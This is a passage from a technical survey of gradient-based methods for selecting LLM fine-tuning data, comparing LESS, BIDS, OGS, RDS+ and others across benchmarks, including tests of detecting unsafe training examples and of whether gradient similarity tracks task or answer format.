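QSGS also has the model write new examples and adds up to 10 of them, choosing those whose gradients cover directions missing from the selection. In a test on MMLU, ranking by score gave 45.9, using the graph cut gave 47.4, and adding the new examples gave 47.9, so most of the improvement came from the graph cut.

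Redundancy can't fully explain the weak results of LESS at this budget. BM25, a standard search method that compares the words in two texts, also ranks each candidate separately and does nothing to avoid near-copies, yet it scored 46.6 on MMLU and 39.8 on BBH, while LESS scored 45.2 and 38.3. Adding diversity isn't always enough either, because the graph cut scored 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than two other rules that spread out the selection.

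Another result raises doubts about how the penalty works. When Zhao and colleagues measured similarity with full gradients instead of random projections, the MMLU score dropped to 45.1. They suggest that cosines between full gradients are so close to zero that the penalty disappears. But random projection approximately preserves cosines, so the penalty should disappear with projected gradients too.

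Zhao and colleagues also report that QSGS matches or nearly matches training on the full pool with Mistral-7B. Both scored 60.4 on MMLU, and on BBH QSGS scored 53.2 and the full pool 53.0. However, Xia and colleagues measured 62.4 on MMLU and 54.9 on BBH for the same model without any fine-tuning, so training on the selected data and training on the full pool lowered these scores by about the same amount. Fine-tuning did help on TyDiQA, where QSGS scored 57.5 and the untuned model 49.6.

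*Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes G2IS, which has also beaten LESS but takes almost the opposite approach to similarity. It starts from a candidate that matches one of the main directions of the query gradients, then repeatedly adds the candidate most similar to the one it added last. The new candidate must not have a negative cosine with any example already chosen, or pull the selection too far from the target direction. A near-copy of the last example would easily meet both conditions.

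With 1% or 5% of the examples selected from each of three pools, G2IS scored higher than LESS in 89 of 90 comparisons and tied in the other. The main comparison has no random-selection baseline, and it doesn't separate the effect of the rule against conflicts from that of the new way of summarizing the query gradients. Still, the results suggest that selecting similar examples need not be a mistake if they don't conflict with each other.

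### Selecting for several tasks at once

To choose data for several tasks, one can put all their query examples in one table, but the highest-score rule then favors tasks with generally higher scores, as it favored MMLU in the seven-benchmark experiment by Dai and colleagues. If all scores for one task lie between 0.10 and 0.12, and all scores for another between 0 and 0.05, the rule chooses only by the first task, although scores for the second vary more across candidates. A high average score means that a query gradient resembles the pool's gradients in general, which doesn't imply that the task has the most to gain.

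In that experiment, scores differed a lot even within a task. On IFEval, the highest average score for a query example was more than 0.0025 above the lowest, although no query example in any task averaged above about 0.001.

BIDS, the balancing method that Dai and colleagues propose, starts by rescaling every column. If $A_{ij}$ is candidate $i$'s score for query example $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that column, the new score is

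$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

BIDS then builds the selection one example at a time. At each step it calculates the average score of the current selection $\mathcal{S}$ for every query example, and adds the candidate that exceeds this average by the most on any one of them:

$$\arg\max_{i\notin\mathcal{S}}\ \max_j\left(\tilde A_{ij}-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}}\tilde A_{kj}\right)$$

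This favors query examples that the selection has covered poorly so far. It does little to prevent near-copies, because once the selection contains thousands of examples, adding one more hardly changes the average.

The table shows average scores on the seven benchmarks for Llama-3-8B, with data from a collection of reasoning problems.

| Share of the pool selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
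| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

LESS fell behind random selection at the two larger budgets, while BIDS stayed ahead. Removing the step-by-step selection from BIDS lowered the averages by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and removing the rescaling as well lowered them by up to 0.7 points more.

Much of the advantage, however, comes from one benchmark, IFEval, where BIDS scored 22.6 at 15% and random selection scored 18.8. On the other six benchmarks, random selection averaged slightly higher, at 50.3 to BIDS's 50.0. The claim that BIDS outperforms training on the full pool also depends on IFEval. After four epochs on 15% of the data, the model averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 after one epoch on the full pool. Without IFEval, the full pool was ahead by 51.8 to 51.0.

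BIDS also provides evidence against adding up scores. As its two steps improved the model, the selected examples' average scores fell on the tasks where they had been highest. Dai and colleagues conclude that a selection with higher scores is not necessarily better.

Round-robin avoids the problem of scale in another way, by comparing candidates only within a column. Nayak and colleagues combined the tables for their five target tasks and found that the selection rules performed much as they had on single tasks. But round-robin gives every query example one turn, so a task with more query examples gets more of the budget. In this test BBH had 81 query examples and GSM8K had 8, so BBH got about ten times as many turns.

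### Protecting other abilities

A query set covers only the abilities that someone thought to include. Fine-tuning can damage other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and the score for the target task does not measure this damage.

In the two-weight model, suppose the loss on some other ability has the gradient $(0,1)$, so raising the second weight makes that ability worse. Candidate C ranks above A because it has a cosine of 1 with the test gradient. But a step on C raises both weights and so harms the other ability, while a step on A changes only the first weight and does not affect that ability.

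Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, try to find examples like A. Their method, OGS, works as follows:

1. Collect 300 to 500 examples of general abilities, including math problems, factual questions and ordinary instructions. Their average gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, represents what the model should keep.
2. Compute each candidate's orthogonality, $1-|\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})|$. It is 1 for a gradient at right angles to the reference, as with A, and 0.29 for C.
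3. Favor candidates from the specialist domain with high orthogonality, and mix in general examples to counteract any remaining damage.
4. Use reinforcement learning on a small model to decide which group of examples to draw from at each stage of training, then apply the same policy to the large model.

A candidate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient for general abilities would improve those abilities, and one with a cosine of −0.5 would harm them, but both get the same orthogonality score. One of the paper's own theorems implies that the best way to protect general abilities is to maximize alignment with their gradient rather than avoid it.

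The researchers selected 10% of the training data in medicine, law and finance, and tested the models in these domains and on three general benchmarks.

| Model | Selection | Domain average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 47.9 | 59.0 |
| | LESS | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| | OGS | 57.9 | 62.0 |
| | All data | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| | LESS | 59.0 | 64.6 |
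| | OGS | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| | All data | 66.0 | 60.3 |

Compared with random selection, LESS improved domain scores but lowered general ones by 3.4 and 4.5 points. This supports the concern that selecting for one target can harm other abilities. The table doesn't include the untuned models, so it can't show whether OGS fully preserved their general abilities.

The comparison also favors OGS because its reference examples included material from GSM8K and MMLU, two of the three general benchmarks, and its training data included some general data. OGS still did better on the third benchmark, a set of science questions, where Llama scored 66.2 with OGS and 60.1 with LESS.

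It is unclear how much of the protection comes from orthogonality. In the ablation table, Qwen3-8B's general average fell only from 72.1 to 71.2 when Zhang and colleagues removed the general examples from training, but the accompanying text gives 53.0 instead of 71.2. If the text is right, the general examples provided nearly all of the protection.

### What a negative score means

A negative score is a reason to leave a candidate out of the selection for that query example, but it doesn't make the candidate a bad example in general, because the candidate may help with another task or at another stage of training. The sign is even harder to interpret in LESS, because Adam's momentum can turn a score negative, as it did for A and C.

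Zero is not a natural dividing line in practice either. When Xia and colleagues plotted their scores, a small group of candidates stood out at the top, and after a sharp drop the rest declined smoothly. For MMLU, none of the 270,000 candidates had a negative score, although it is unlikely that all of them would help. BIDS subtracts each column's average, so every query example has candidates with negative scores. The scoring method can therefore change a score's sign without changing how the candidates rank for a query example.

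For TyDiQA and BBH, some candidates did have negative scores. Xia and colleagues read some of the lowest-scoring examples but found no obvious pattern. One example asked for random items that would be useful on a desert island, and the answer suggested a hockey skate, for its blades and laces. Another was a multiple-choice question about where to buy an antique cupboard. It isn't clear from either text why training on it would make a model worse at the target task.

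When choosing 5% of a pool, the sign of a score hardly matters because the cut-off is usually far above zero. The sign matters more when cleaning a dataset by deleting harmful examples, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 in fewer steps after removing texts with negative values, but Luo and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring examples had no reliable effect in instruction tuning.

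## Whether gradient similarity tracks the task or the form of the answer

The lowest-scoring examples in LESS showed no obvious pattern, but the highest-scoring ones resembled the target task. Researchers disagree about how they resemble it. Xia and colleagues hold that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target. Others argue that gradient similarity mainly reflects the form of the answer, such as a single letter or a short phrase. Ordinary data rarely distinguishes the two explanations, because tasks of the same kind tend to share a format. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are often multiple-choice.

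LESS should find useful examples in any format if gradient similarity tracks the reasoning a task requires. If it tracks the form of the answer instead, LESS will miss examples that teach the right skill in another format and select examples that match the target task only in format.

### The Bengali example

Xia and colleagues illustrate their view with a TyDiQA query that includes a Bengali passage about the history of Bengal and asks when Bengal was divided. The answer is 1905. The table shows a top choice from each of three methods.

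| Method | Example chosen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | A Bengali sentence about cricket with a missing word | India |
| Similarity of hidden states | A hateful Bengali post to classify | personal |
| LESS | An English passage about quantum computers, with a question about when one was first shown to be possible | 1998 |

The other two methods chose examples in the same language as the query. LESS chose one in a different language but with the same task, answering a question from a passage. However, both answers are years, and the loss covers only the answer tokens, so the form of the answer could also explain the choice. Separating the two explanations would require examples that share only the task or only the answer form with the query, such as a passage-based question with a long answer, or a question that has a year as its answer but no passage.

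Two further examples fit the form explanation less well. For an MMLU question about the value of the digit 5 in 145,826, LESS chose a multiple-choice problem about ratios, while hidden-state similarity chose one about a school bully. Both have a letter as the answer, so format alone can't explain why LESS chose the mathematical one. For a BBH question about whether a sentence on basketball is plausible, the reference answer gives its reasoning before concluding "yes". LESS chose a question about whether peanuts are vegetables, whose answer gives the verdict before the reasoning. Three hand-picked examples aren't enough to decide whether gradient similarity tracks the task or the form of the answer.

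Xia and colleagues attribute LESS's selections partly to format. For MMLU, LESS selected mostly from a collection with multiple-choice questions. For TyDiQA, it selected heavily from a collection with many questions about passages, and for BBH, from one with written-out reasoning.

### Earlier evidence for form

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) separated format from content within one dataset. In each example, the model must answer "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers shuffled the answers, which kept the format but broke the link between question and answer. When they began fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model, the gradients from the real and shuffled data had a cosine of almost 1, so the model was learning little besides the format. After 400 steps, the cosine had dropped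 to about 0.2.

This suggests that format matters less once a model has learned it. LESS takes its gradients from a warm-up run of similar length, but that run mixes many formats, so the model can't learn to use just one.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, found mixed evidence. They asked models how confident they were in an answer, then retrieved two groups of training texts. One group shared words with the question and answer, and the other shared words with the request for a confidence rating. They then compared the gradient cosines of the two groups in pairs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the texts matching the question and answer had the higher cosine 1.42 times as often as the texts matching the confidence request. In a 13-billion-parameter model from the same series, the ratio was 0.78, so the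 texts matching the confidence request had the higher cosine more often. The gradients covered only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, so the result may not hold for the rest of the model.

A match in form can still predict a real effect. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe. They ranked the examples in one instruction collection by how similar their gradients were to those of ten hateful examples, and 32 of the top 100 were questions about mathematics or unit conversion. Although such questions have no obvious connection with hate speech, fine-tuning on randomly chosen mathematics questions, or on randomly chosen answers in list form, made models more harmful than fine-tuning on random examples did.

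### Varying task and format independently

Kim, Jung and colleagues, in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested the two explanations directly. They took questions from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They then presented each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

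- a judgment, answered with True/False or Yes/No;
- a choice among four options, labeled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4;
- JSON, a structured data format in which an answer might look like `{"answer": "Paris"}`.

This produced 35 datasets. Any two of them could share a task without sharing a format, or a format without sharing a task.

The researchers computed the answer gradients of 64 examples from each dataset. They left out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that shared answer tokens couldn't create similarity there. They compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers and averaged the cosine similarities over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

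Noise in the gradients pulls cosines toward zero, more strongly in some datasets than in others. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues treat each normalized gradient in dataset $A$ as a direction $\mu_A$ that the whole dataset shares, plus independent noise $\eta_i$:

$$g_i=\sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A+\sqrt{1-c_A}\,\eta_i$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within the dataset. Between two datasets, the noise cancels on average, and the expected cosine is $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)$. Dividing the measured average $\hat c(A,B)$ by the first factor recovers the alignment of the shared directions:

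$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

For example, if the cosines within two datasets average 0.25 and 0.16, and the cosines between them average 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

| What the two datasets share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Answer format, but not task | about 0.4 |
| Task, but not format class | about 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 |

The last row averages 280 pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so an alignment of 0.4 is far outside the noise. Gradients from the same questions in two different classes of format were no more similar than gradients from unrelated questions.

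The pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families. It also held at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo (from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens), at ten checkpoints of Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's later training. So instruction tuning didn't remove the effect of format, although in the True/False experiment the effect faded within 400 steps.

Gradients also carry information about the task. After the correction, every dataset has an alignment of 1 with itself, but datasets that share a format and differ in task have an alignment of only about 0.4. Some of the drop may come from differences in style or length between the benchmarks. Still, among candidates in the same format, the task could determine which ones rank highest.

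None of the experiment's seven formats includes a written-out solution, the case that matters most to the claim about reasoning. When the answer is one letter, the loss covers almost none of the content, because nearly all of it is in the question. A worked solution puts much more of the task into the answer, so its gradient might reflect more of the task. In addition, the corrected cosine describes the average direction of a dataset, whereas LESS ranks single examples.

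Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only five English question-answering benchmarks, that JSON was the only structured format, and that they chose how to group the formats themselves. They also note that data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. They do not dispute the measured gains of LESS, only the explanation that gradients identify skills.

### What LESS selected

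Kim and colleagues then examined the selections that LESS's developers had published. Each target has three selections of 13,533 examples, made with different random seeds. The researchers used a set of rules to sort the examples by answer format, then compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The selections for every target over-represented that target's own format.

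| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

The last column, the product of the two before it, helps interpret the factor of 3.7. The pool has roughly 2,400 examples with an option letter as the answer, and LESS selected only about 450 of them for MMLU, although the selection had room for all of them several times over. A method that matched only the answer format would have selected far more. Answers longer than twelve words without explicit reasoning make up two-thirds of the pool, but their share of the MMLU selection was only a fifth of that. LESS thus excluded answers unlike the target's more consistently than it selected exact matches,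 which fits the earlier finding that its selections resemble the target in answer length.

The sorting rules also make mistakes. They matched human labels on 27 of 30 examples, and they assigned only 6% of the collection of written-out reasoning to that format. When the researchers counted the whole collection as reasoning, the over-representation for BBH fell from 2.4 to 1.7 times. Because the pool contains tasks in their usual formats, the audit can't show whether LESS chose these examples for their format or for the skills that come with it.

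### Finding unsafe examples among lookalikes

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data attribution that also covers data selection, tests for a related confusion. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They then used each method to rank the training examples by their similarity to 10 or 30 other unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 safe refusals. One unsafe example explains how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. In one of the safe refusals, the user asks how to treat women as the Taliban do, and the answer declines to help.

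The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. A random ranking would score about 0.01. DataInf, like EK-FAC, approximates the inverse Hessian, and both needed too much compute to run on the larger model. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize unsafe text, and its scores don't depend on the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | With refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | With refusals |
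|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |
| Hidden states | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding about a hundred refusals substantially lowered the average score of every attribution method, while WildGuard's hardly changed. LESS's score fell most with the 8-billion-parameter model on JailbreakBench, one of the three sources, from 0.767 to 0.114. Using cosines instead of inner products helped more than adding curvature did. Hidden states had the same weakness, so it isn't specific to gradient methods.

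Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to similar style, which is different from the match in answer format that Kim and colleagues measured. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions are both ordinary prose, but they do opposite things. The examples are similar mainly in the kind of request. Schoenegger and Roth found another kind of similarity when they inspected the nearest neighbors of selected examples by hand. Safety refusals often had gradients close to those of answers about a model's knowledge cutoff date, which are on a different topic but also don't solve a task. "Form" is therefore too narrow a term for everything besides skill that can make two gradients similar.

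The choice of query answers also strongly affects the result. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the reference answers in the query set with equally unsafe answers written by a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS's score on JailbreakBench dropped from 1.000 to 0.002, and the queries no longer identified the unsafe training data. The researchers suggest that such answers produce noisy gradients. Another possible reason is that a model tends to assign high probability to its own text, which leaves little gradient to compare.

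Better detection didn't always lead to a safer model, however. In the version without refusals, the researchers removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained. With Llama-3.1-8B and data from ToxicChat, another of the three sources, this reduced the share of fully harmful responses to test prompts from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS, 27.3% with WildGuard and 29.3% with hidden states. LESS led to the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and data source, although WildGuard had been better at detection than LESS in seven of them and hidden states in four.

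This could mean that gradients identify the unsafe examples that affect the model most. But the differences are uncertain, because the researchers averaged over repeated responses, apparently from a single training run. When they used hidden states to choose 30 examples to remove, the share of harmful responses on JailbreakBench rose from 60% to 74%. They didn't repeat the retraining with refusals in the data. In that case, removing the highest-ranked examples could also remove examples that make the model safer.

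### Tracing facts when words no longer give them away

In the unsafe-data test, the examples differed in what the answer did. Another DATE-LM task keeps the format the same and varies only the facts. On earlier tests of this kind, word matching had an advantage because the sources shared many words with the queries. On one such test with Llama-3.1-8B, BM25, a word-matching method, put 87% of the true sources in its top 50, compared with 26% for gradient cosine and 4% for LESS.

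Jiao and colleagues therefore changed facts in the training data by replacing a given answer, such as "Italy", with another, such as "Canada", in half of the examples with that answer. The model learned from one altered example that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. It then also generated the false claim that the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, which was not in its training data. The task was to trace such errors to the altered examples among 5,473 training examples. The table shows the share of the altered examples that each method ranked in its top 50.

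| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Inner product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

A random list of 50 would contain about 1% of the altered examples, so gradients clearly carry information about content when the format is constant. Their advantage over hidden states disappeared in the largest model, and curvature again added little. The swap also left some overlap in words, since the false answer appears in both the query and the altered examples. BM25 still usually ranked a correct source at or near the top, but it missed most of the others.

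Gradient cosine and hidden states found the same share of altered examples with Llama-3.1-8B, but retraining again showed a difference between them. After the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each swap, the retrained model still gave the false answer to 1% of the queries with gradient cosine, 20% with hidden states, 23% with LESS and 33% with the inner product. The researchers did not compare these results with removing random examples. They also used only queries that the first model had always answered falsely, so some improvement was likely in any new training run. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the overall drop in false answers.

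### Discarding data by score

Given these results, it is risky to delete examples only because they score highly for a set of harmful queries. The highest-ranked examples can include refusals, and removing those would weaken the behavior the filtering is meant to protect. For unsafe text, a classifier such as WildGuard can check the list first, but many other unwanted behaviors have no such classifier.

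Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, propose changing the query instead. They argue that a single query example draws attention to its wording, so they replace its loss with a measure of the unwanted trait. This measure is the inner product of the model's hidden state $a(x)$ with a direction $v$ that represents the trait, such as "evil". The score of a training example $z$ is then

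$$\nabla\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

They tested the new score on four fine-tuning datasets, including medical advice and computer code, in which half of the examples were harmless and half were flawed or harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model less "evil", as rated by another language model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The two halves of each dataset covered the same kind of task, so a broad match in format is unlikely to explain the success.

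A much faster method skips gradients and takes the inner product of $v$ with the training example's hidden state. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, versus 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and often worked about as well. Both methods need a direction that reliably represents the trait. The tests didn't include refusals that resemble the harmful examples.

A low score is an equally weak reason to discard an example. Kim and colleagues found that questions from the target benchmark had an alignment of about zero when they were written in a different class of format. Selecting by score could therefore discard examples of the target task. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing gradient methods with baselines that control for format. One such baseline would choose at random among candidates that have the target's answer format and length. If it raised the benchmark score as much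 as LESS does, the gradients would add nothing beyond the format. Xia and colleagues compared LESS with random selection from the whole pool and with selection by word matching and by hidden states, but not with a baseline that controls for format.

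## Whether the selected data make better models

An influence score predicts how training on an example will change the loss on the query set, but people select data to get a model that gives correct answers. To test whether selection achieves this, researchers fine-tune a model on the selected examples and compare its benchmark scores with those of models fine-tuned on random examples, on the whole pool, or not at all.

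### Lower loss without better answers

The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the reference answer, whereas a multiple-choice test checks only which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and the next most likely option 0.30. The loss is 0.92 and the model answers correctly. If training raises these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.50, the loss falls to 0.80, but the model now answers incorrectly.

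Long answers allow a larger gap between loss and accuracy. For example, a reference solution might have 100 tokens, one of which is the final number. If the model learns the style of such solutions, its loss on each of the other 99 tokens might fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The average loss then falls from 0.50 to 0.41, even if the probability that the model gives the right number drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

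Xia and colleagues plotted query loss and accuracy at successive checkpoints for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and found that lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy. They attribute this to tasks that require long answers. In all their experiments, they evaluated the model on the query set after each epoch and used the best checkpoint for the final test. They acknowledge that choosing the checkpoint this way might bias the results, since TyDiQA has only nine query examples, but they saw no effect on the comparisons between methods.

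The most direct way to lower the query loss is to train on the query set itself. Xia and colleagues' detailed figures for this are mixed, although they describe the result as a drastic loss of performance. Llama-2-7B's average on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH rose from 43.4 without fine-tuning to 45.5 after training on the query examples, compared with 49.3 after training on data selected by LESS. Mistral-7B's average fell from 55.6 to 53.2.

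A small query set is also a weak stand-in for the task it comes from. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test loss that includes the distance between the selected data and the query set, the distance between the query set and the test set, and the training loss. It also has a term for the best loss that any selection could reach on all three sets, and a sampling term proportional to

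$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}}$$

where $B$ is the budget, $M$ the number of query examples and $n_{\text{test}}$ the number of test examples. For 10,000 selected examples and TyDiQA's 9 query and 5,077 test examples, the three parts are 0.01, 0.67 and 0.01. Almost all of this uncertainty therefore comes from the size of the query set, and no selection method can reduce it. The proof applies to losses that measure the distance between a prediction and the right answer, which cross-entropy does not do, so it is only a rough guide for language models.

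### The results of LESS in 2024

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their 270,000 examples and trained for four epochs. The scores below are averages of three runs, except those for the untuned models and the models trained on the full pool.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
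| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five of them. On average, LESS and the full pool were nearly level for the two Llama models, but LESS was 2.3 points ahead for Mistral-7B.

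On MMLU, however, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B did best without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data selected by LESS lowered their scores, though not as much as fine-tuning on randomly selected data. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pool may contain little that could still improve these models on MMLU. A comparison with random selection alone would have hidden the drop and made LESS look successful.

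Training on the full pool took about 20 times as many steps as training on 5% of it. Xia and colleagues trained on small selections for more epochs to make up for this, but performance did not improve, so the number of steps does not explain the full pool's higher scores.

They also compared LESS with three ways of choosing data for Llama-2-7B that take less computation. The first was BM25, the word-matching method. The second, DSIR, compares how often short sequences of words occur and samples candidates with frequencies similar to the query set's. The third compares the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, at the last layer and last token of each example.

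| Selection | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
| Hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |

Two of the three alternatives did worse than random selection. Xia and colleagues attribute DSIR's poor results to its tendency to choose short texts and to the small query sets, which contain too few word sequences to estimate their frequencies. They offer no such explanation for the hidden states, and later studies got much better results using hidden states.

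On two further tasks, with ten query examples each, LESS again beat random selection, but it beat the full pool on only one of them. On GSM8K, the model scored 17.0 with random data, 21.0 with LESS and 30.5 with the full pool. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 41.0 with random data, 48.0 with LESS and 44.0 with the full pool. Xia and colleagues explain that the pool contains many examples similar to GSM8K problems, so a 5% budget forces LESS to discard useful data.

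### Hidden states as a cheaper alternative

Ivison and colleagues improved the hidden-state method and called their version RDS+. It uses every token of an example instead of only the last one. If $h_i$ is the last layer's hidden state at token $i$ and the example has $L$ tokens, its representation is

$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_i\,h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

For three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state reflects only the text up to its token, so later states reflect more of the text. RDS+ then compares a candidate with a query example by the cosine of their representations. It needs neither gradients nor a warm-up run.

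The researchers sampled 200,000 examples from the sources considered for Tulu 2, an open collection of instruction data. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on each selection for two epochs. All query-based methods used the round-robin rule. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source.

| Task | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
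| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

RDS+ had the highest average, but most of its lead over LESS comes from Codex. Without that task, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. The gap on Codex amounts to about 18 of the test's 148 problems. The scores for LESS and RDS+ also come from one training run per task, while those for random selection are averages of three. The table is good evidence that a method that needs much less compute can match LESS, but weaker evidence that RDS+ is better in general.

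Ivison and colleagues left LESS out of their tests on the full pool of 5.8 million examples because computing gradients at three checkpoints for every example was beyond their budget. Choosing 10,000 examples from this larger pool raised the average for RDS+ from 46.4 to 50.5, while balanced random selection scored 41.1. Much of the gain came from GSM8K (20.9 to 33.9) and AlpacaEval (42.3 to 53.5). Selection by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, got worse with the larger pool.

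RDS+ also worked when a single training set had to serve all seven tasks. With 326,000 examples selected from the large pool, Llama-2-7B averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the hand-assembled Tulu 2 mixture. With Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 examples from the sources of Tulu 3, a newer collection, RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection 74.7. But when the researchers replaced the query examples with difficult user requests from another benchmark, Arena Hard, the average with Llama-3.1-8B fell to 67.3. Selection with a poorly matched query set can therefore produce a much worse model than random selection.

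Jiao and colleagues included a similar test in *DATE-LM*. They selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples from the Tulu 3 sources and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them for two epochs with LoRA. The table gives the range over three runs for random selection.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
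| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS scored within the range of random selection on MMLU and GSM8K and below it on BBH. RDS+ scored above the range on MMLU and BBH. To save computation, Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with one checkpoint, a shortcut that had lowered its scores in the original experiments, so these results don't show LESS at its best. The table has no scores for the untuned model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on any of these selections improved the model.

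A companion test on pretraining data gave similar results. Jiao and colleagues selected 100,000 of one million web texts for a short final stage of training a one-billion-parameter model. When the model had already trained for 30,000 steps, random selection averaged 49.8 on seven benchmarks, while gradient cosine and BM25, which matches words, both averaged 50.3. A classifier that rates texts' educational value did best, with 50.6. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.1 points, so gradient cosine had a small but real advantage over random selection and none over BM25.

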